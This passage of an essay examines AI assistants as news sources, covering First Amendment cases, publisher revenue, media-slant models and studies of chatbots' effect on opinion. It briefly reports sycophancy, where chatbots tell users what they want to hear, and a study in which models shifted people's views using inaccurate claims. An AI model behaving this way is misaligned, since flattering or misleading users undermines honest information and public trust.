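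*Moody* left some room for a different result. Kagan's opinion did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform makes an editorial choice when it lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, infers that AI systems may have weaker protection when they function more like tools than speakers.

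A California judge took up the point about users' behaviour in August 2026, when he refused to block a state law restricting addictive feeds for children. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he compared the feeds to a mirror that shows users their own interests, and held that they were not the platforms' speech. If courts applied this reasoning to assistants, one that followed its maker's published principles with every user would look like an editor. It would then have more constitutional protection than one that agreed with each user, as GPT did about abortion in Timoneda's experiment, because that assistant would look more like the mirror.

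No American court has settled whether an assistant's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE objected that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

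In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* (2025) contrasts *Garcia* with the Georgia ruling, which it describes as suggesting that such output could be expressive speech. But *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the *Walters* court never addressed that question. It also argues that judges focus too much on whether there is a speaker, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well.

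Listeners' rights can be used to argue for or against regulation. In *Red Lion* they justified a rule that added voices, while Barthold uses them to argue that the government may not restrict what Americans hear from AI. A law requiring providers to publish system prompts or test results would help listeners without changing the AI's answers, so it should be easier to defend than a required balance of views, though companies could still challenge it as compelled speech. A company that claims an editor's freedom in an American court will find it harder to claim, as Google did in Munich, that the content isn't its own.

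### Whether different views need only a channel

Rules like the one in *Red Lion* assume that different views already exist and only need a way to reach the public. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that this assumption fails for generative AI:

1. Models learn mostly from the internet, where English-language and Western writing dominates.
2. Training compresses this writing into billions of numbers, and nobody can separate out or remove one tradition's influence.
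3. Post-training changes what a model says without changing what it knows.
4. As people come to rely on such models, they form their opinions within the majority's way of thinking. Minority views lose ground even though nobody has censored them.

Abiri and Towfigh conclude that the law must regulate how companies train models. They contrast this with cases such as *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that democracy requires varied programmes as well as formal access to the airwaves. The company in that case had won a national television licence in 1999 and was ready to broadcast, but it waited about ten years for the frequencies it needed.

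The argument works best for communities that have published little online. Abiri and Towfigh report that the best models score about 70% on a test in English and 40% in Swahili. Their footnote gives a smaller gap between English and Yoruba, 80.7% against 57.0%. Giving Swahili publishers a right to appear in answers would not fix a model's poor grasp of the language.

The third step is doubtful, since Peter and colleagues' review suggests that changes to post-training could make answers more varied. Retrieval can also supply what a model never learned, so a Kenyan newspaper needs only a channel to reach readers if an assistant can find and quote it.

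xAI changed Grok's answers overnight by rewriting a few sentences of its system prompt, so Abiri and Towfigh go too far when they write that generative AI has "no editorial gate to regulate". They also say that building such models is permanently beyond the reach of minority communities, but these communities can adapt open-weight models. They themselves cite a design in which a large model draws on smaller ones, each trained on one community's writing.

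Regulating training data would carry its own danger. Outsiders can see very little of what goes into a model, so a government that decided the mix of data could influence every answer with little risk of discovery. But Abiri and Towfigh are right that access is useless when there is nothing to pass on, so a law that made assistants include local reporting would not help a town that has no reporters.

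### Who pays the reporters

An assistant can read ten thousand pages of council minutes and may notice something that no reporter has, but it cannot attend a ministry briefing or gain a source's trust and persuade her to talk. If a user tells an assistant about a bribe, the conversation is private, whereas a newspaper could investigate the story and print it. Assistants therefore depend on journalists for most news, and they do not always report the journalists' work accurately.

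In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a test of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The companies have since replaced the models, so these rates do not describe current assistants. The journalists also work for broadcasters that compete with assistants for attention.

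Newspapers make many mistakes too. In a survey Maier published in 2005, the sources for American newspaper stories found errors in 61% of the stories. That figure includes minor errors, so it isn't directly comparable to the EBU's. An assistant that summarizes such stories can pass on their mistakes and add its own. Readers may then trust a newspaper less because of an error the assistant introduced.

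Newspapers are also losing the visits that help pay for reporting. AI summaries probably account for part of the loss, since people in the Pew study clicked on fewer results when one appeared. The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google, alleging that it made publishers choose between allowing AI overviews of their work and disappearing from search. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on September 30, 2026. He found that the publishers had only expected traffic in return for their content, and that "an expectation is not an agreement", according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*.

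Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* quotes Mehta expressing sympathy for publishers, journalists and others whose work Google "takes and repurposes without compensation". He thought legislators should deal with the problem, because antitrust law was not a substitute for their powers. According to Engadget's *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, publishers can keep pages out of AI overviews and still appear in ordinary results. This option helps less as AI features take up more of the results page.

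Britain's competition authority proposed in January 2026 requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI overviews without leaving search, and to credit them properly when it uses their work. Opting out gives a publisher control, but not necessarily any money. Suppose seven newspapers report the ministry's waiting-time figures. If one withdraws, the assistant can use the other six and give almost the same answer, so its provider has little reason to pay. A paper with an exclusive interview has more to offer, but only briefly, because copyright protects only the wording and rivals can repeat the facts. If the best newspapers opt out, users may get their news from worse ones.

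Publishers could bargain better together, since an assistant that lost access to all seven papers would have little information about the figures. But an association strong enough to bargain with Google might also shut out new publications, as the Associated Press once did. The think tank IPPR wants AI companies to pay for news and label the sources of their answers.

Infobae's *La justicia estadounidense avala a Google ante las demandas* (2026) describes a pilot programme, announced the day after Mehta's ruling, in which Google has voluntarily paid about a hundred publishers whose articles contribute significantly to its AI search features. This money could support reporting, but it could also make newspapers easier to influence. A paper that gets a fifth of its income from Google has a reason to hesitate before investigating the company, just as Latin American papers hesitated to offend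 the governments that bought their advertising. If an independent body set the payment formula, Google would have less to threaten papers with.

Public money could also pay for reporting. In 2021, UNESCO's member states endorsed the Windhoek+30 Declaration, which calls information a public good and asks governments to help keep independent media financially viable. Mill's distinction between paying for schools and controlling what they teach would apply here, so a government that paid for reporters at the ministry's briefings would have to let others choose them.

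## The case for a common source of facts

The American journalist Walter Lippmann wanted public money to pay for establishing the facts. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he proposed that each of the ten departments in the US Cabinet should have a permanent bureau of experts to find out the facts before politicians acted on them. He thought that democracies neglected whatever voters and officials could not see. For example, he wrote that infant death rates often fell after comparative figures were published, because the figures made the babies as visible as if they had "elected an alderman".

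Lippmann knew that politicians would pressure such experts. He recalled an American ambassador who said he never reported anything to Washington that would not cheer up the people at home. He therefore proposed giving the bureaus' staff jobs for life, protected funding, and the right to examine any paper and question any official. He also expected power to tempt the experts to act as censors and pass on only the facts they thought appropriate. His one institutional safeguard was to separate the people who investigate from the people who decide.

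The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967) that freedom of opinion is a farce if people have no reliable factual information and dispute the facts themselves. Two people can usefully disagree about whether to spend more on hospitals, but not if one thinks waiting times have doubled and the other thinks they have halved. Arendt worried most about organized lying by governments, such as the Soviet histories that left out Leon Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution. She thought that people who meet enough of these lies lose their sense of what is real, rather than coming to believe them all. She looked to courts, universities and a free press to protect the facts.

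The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more worried about audiences splitting up. In *Republic.com* (2001) he argued that people who choose all their own news miss subjects and opinions they would not have looked for, and share fewer experiences with other citizens. In 2005 he and two colleagues asked small groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change and two other issues. After talking to like-minded neighbours, people in Boulder mostly became more liberal and people in Colorado Springs more conservative.

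### How competition can add slant

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) presents a model in which newspapers that compete for profit can push such audiences further apart. The newspapers all receive the same facts and cannot invent any, but they can slant a story by leaving some out. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can give only the new level, beside a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another can report a rise of just 0.2 points and quote a cheerful stock market strategist. Readers dislike news that contradicts their beliefs, but they also dislike heavy slant.

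If those two dislikes are equally strong, a paper pleases a reader most by reporting something halfway between the facts and what the reader already believes. Suppose −1 means that hospital waiting times are getting much worse and +1 means that they are getting much better, while the facts show a slight improvement of 0.2. The model then gives these reports:

| What readers believe | One newspaper reports | Two newspapers report |
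|---|---|---|
| Everyone believes +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Beliefs range evenly from −1 to +1 | 0.1 | −0.65 and 0.85 |

When readers share a belief, a second newspaper makes the news cheaper but no more accurate. When readers disagree, a single newspaper aims for the middle so that it can sell to all of them. Two newspapers move apart, because if they were alike they could compete only by cutting prices. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), Mullainathan compares them to two sellers who take opposite sides of a beach. In the model, one paper slants its news to −1.5 on the scale of beliefs and the other to +1.5, and both positions are more extreme than any reader's.

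The model also supports having many sources. A reader who buys both newspapers finds the good news in one and the bad in the other, so she recovers all the facts. This works only if the papers slant in opposite directions. If all their readers share a prejudice, both papers leave out the same facts and she learns nothing from the second. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that accuracy depends more on readers having different beliefs than on competition.

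This does not contradict Besley and Prat, whose model deals with pressure from a politician rather than from customers. A second newspaper can make it more expensive for a government to bribe the press and still leave someone who reads only one paper with a more slanted account.

A company that sells one assistant to everybody is like the single newspaper with divided readers, so it has a reason to aim for the middle. But unlike a newspaper, it can also give each customer a different text. If it tailored every answer by the same halfway rule, the most hopeful user would get 0.6 and the gloomiest −0.4. Those answers would be less slanted than the two rival newspapers, but users would no longer be reading the same account.

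### The argument for AI assistants

Early in 2026 several writers argued that AI assistants would bring divided audiences back together. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes diverging media, which make people's views of the world less alike, from converging media, which make them more alike. He counts social media as diverging and the three American television networks of the mid-20th century as converging. He expects assistants to converge too, because companies train them on very similar text and they answer most people similarly. Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, adds that Americans mostly talk politics with members of their own party, whereas an assistant has learned from the writing of members of both parties.

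The philosopher Dan Williams calls assistants a "technocratising force" in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as saying that social media moved power from experts to the masses, and that assistants move influence back towards expert opinion. Williams thinks they may do this better than experts can. An assistant can take a worried parent through the evidence on vaccines and autism, answering each doubt without getting tired or making her feel stupid.

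According to the website Hvylya, Williams compares assistants with Lippmann's bureaus and thinks they have advantages over human staff. But Lippmann's experts would have collected new facts and would have had the right to open a department's files. An assistant can usefully explain what experts have already published, but it cannot make the health ministry reveal how it counts patients.

AI companies also have a commercial reason to be accurate, as Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) explains. A social media company can profit from a false post that holds people's attention, but a law firm will not pay for a model that gets cases wrong. It is hard to make a model careful only for lawyers, and xAI's trouble with Grok suggests that a crude political slant is bad for business. This argument works well for mistakes that customers discover. A lawyer soon finds out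 that a cited case does not exist, but someone asking about waiting times may never learn that the answer left out a surgeon.

In The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, Jerusalem Demsas calls AI a centralizing technology and compares it to the printing press. People remember printing for helping Luther defy the Church, but it also made London's English the standard and displaced many other varieties. Cheap, identical documents let governments collect taxes and apply the same laws across a whole country. Demsas expects AI to centralize because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and they hire from the same few thousand researchers. She admits that people can get an assistant to argue for almost anything, but replies that this variety in output doesn't make production less centralized.

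Matthews, by contrast, treats printing as the classic diverging technology, because it let readers put contradictory texts side by side. Both descriptions fit, because printing standardized written language while multiplying the texts written in it. A common language helped rival authors reach the same readers. An assistant could also standardize the content, a much larger change. Demsas herself warns that a shared picture of reality need not be true.

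### What the data measure

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch tested the theory with tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society. The answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He found that every chatbot he tested steered conversations away from extreme positions. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left.

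James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that language models played all the users in these conversations, and that Burn-Murdoch gave half of them opinions based on the survey. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's reply. Suppose two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale and the chatbot's reply to both is 55. They end at 19 and 83, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64. The gap would shrink by a fifth whatever the reply was, as long as both users received the same one, so the size of the effect is an assumption.

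The analysis does show where the chatbots' replies stood. Rosen-Birch unfairly accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots still drew hardliners towards the centre when they knew the users' politics. The result might be different over months of conversation with a real person, and Matthews calls sycophancy his biggest reason for doubt. Even on Burn-Murdoch's figures, Grok users and GPT users would move towards different centres.

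Evidence from real users is more mixed. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 1.7 million requests in which people on X asked Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. In *Fact-check?* (2026), which gives later figures from this research, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok did almost as well as a professional, though the professionals often disagreed about these claims. Two assistants that agree on about half of such claims are not yet a common source of facts.

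Users had also begun to sort themselves by party. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, but when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines. If this sorting continues, companies will have the same incentive to slant their answers in opposite directions as the two newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, though the study does not show that they have done so.

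There is better evidence that a conversation with an assistant can correct a false belief. Vox cites a 2024 study in which believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds after debating with a chatbot, and the change lasted. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the theories. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models can also shift people's views towards whichever side researchers choose, often with inaccurate claims.

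### When everyone agrees on a mistake

Experts can all be wrong at once, and an assistant that follows them will repeat their mistake to everyone. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public, as a fact, that Covid-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter disputing this, and the organization eventually accepted that the virus spreads through the air. The scientists could object because they had done their own research and could publish it in journals the organization did not control. People who took all their health advice from one deferential assistant might have learned of the dispute much later.

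The American television networks show both the attraction and the danger of a shared account. Matthews quotes figures showing that in the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of the three networks' newscasts. Smith credits the media monopolies of that period with keeping out agitators such as Charles Coughlin, a radio host of the 1930s who praised Hitler. Because the country trusted a few programmes, dissent on one of them also had great force, as when the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite turned against the Vietnam War in 1968.

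Such dissent was rare, because the networks relied overwhelmingly on official sources. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced on television that North Vietnam had attacked American ships again in the Gulf of Tonkin. This second attack had not happened, but the three competing newsrooms gave the public no independent check on what the government said. Three days later Congress authorized Johnson to use force, with only two senators voting against.

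Whoever controls a common source also gains the trust it has earned. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*, reports a forecast that autumn by Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that chatbots could become people's default source for facts within ten years, much as many people came to treat the once-distrusted Wikipedia as authoritative. He expects people to take nearly all simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, to chatbots, leaving contested questions and storytelling to journalists. But he called this outcome neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable, and wants journalists to have a say in how AI companies design their systems.

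A common source does least harm on simple questions, because people can often discover its mistakes. A voter whose AI assistant gives her the wrong list of candidates will see the right one on the ballot paper. But years of correct answers to such questions may lead her to trust the assistant about who is to blame for hospital waiting lists. If the assistant were then sold, the new owner would control the system prompt of a source she already trusted. Lippmann wanted to entrench his bureaus so firmly that Congress could destroy them only by an open attack, whereas a company can quietly reassign the employees who shape its assistant's answers.

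### Two ways of reaching agreement

Defenders of dispersed sources also want people to agree on facts. Milton and Hand hoped that open argument would lead people to the truth, and so to agreement. They differ from defenders of a common source over how people should reach that agreement. Suppose three reporters separately investigate whether waiting times really fell, and each has an 80% chance of being right. If all three reach the same conclusion, it is right about 98% of the time. Three readers who ask one assistant that is 80% accurate will also agree, but their answer is right only 80% of the time.

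The common facts that Lippmann, Arendt and Sunstein wanted could come from dispersed sources. Lippmann's ten bureaus would have used comparable measures and exchanged records, which would have helped each notice the others' errors. Arendt relied on several institutions outside the government's control, and Sunstein valued newspapers and broadcasters that reached a wide public, of which there could be many. Common facts and dispersed sources begin to conflict when one organization selects and composes what nearly everybody reads, because most people will then not see the evidence that it is wrong.

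On present evidence, when assistants lead people to agree, it is mainly because people receive similar answers, and much less because they compare independent sources. Most regular users of chatbot apps use only one, people rarely open the pages that Google's AI summaries cite, and models from different companies share many mistakes. Two experiments in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* show a similar effect on a small scale. People who saw an AI summary wrote better comments, but their comments also became more like the summary. Someone who later read ten of those comments might think ten people had reached the same view independently.

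An assistant can still pass on agreement that other people reached by comparing evidence. When it tells a parent that vaccines do not cause autism, it draws on studies by researchers in several countries, who used different data and could have found a link. Other scientists have compared those studies, even though the parent has not. On the morning a ministry announces new waiting times, nobody has yet compared the figures with other evidence. The assistant may have only the press release and a few articles based on it, but its answer can sound just as settled.
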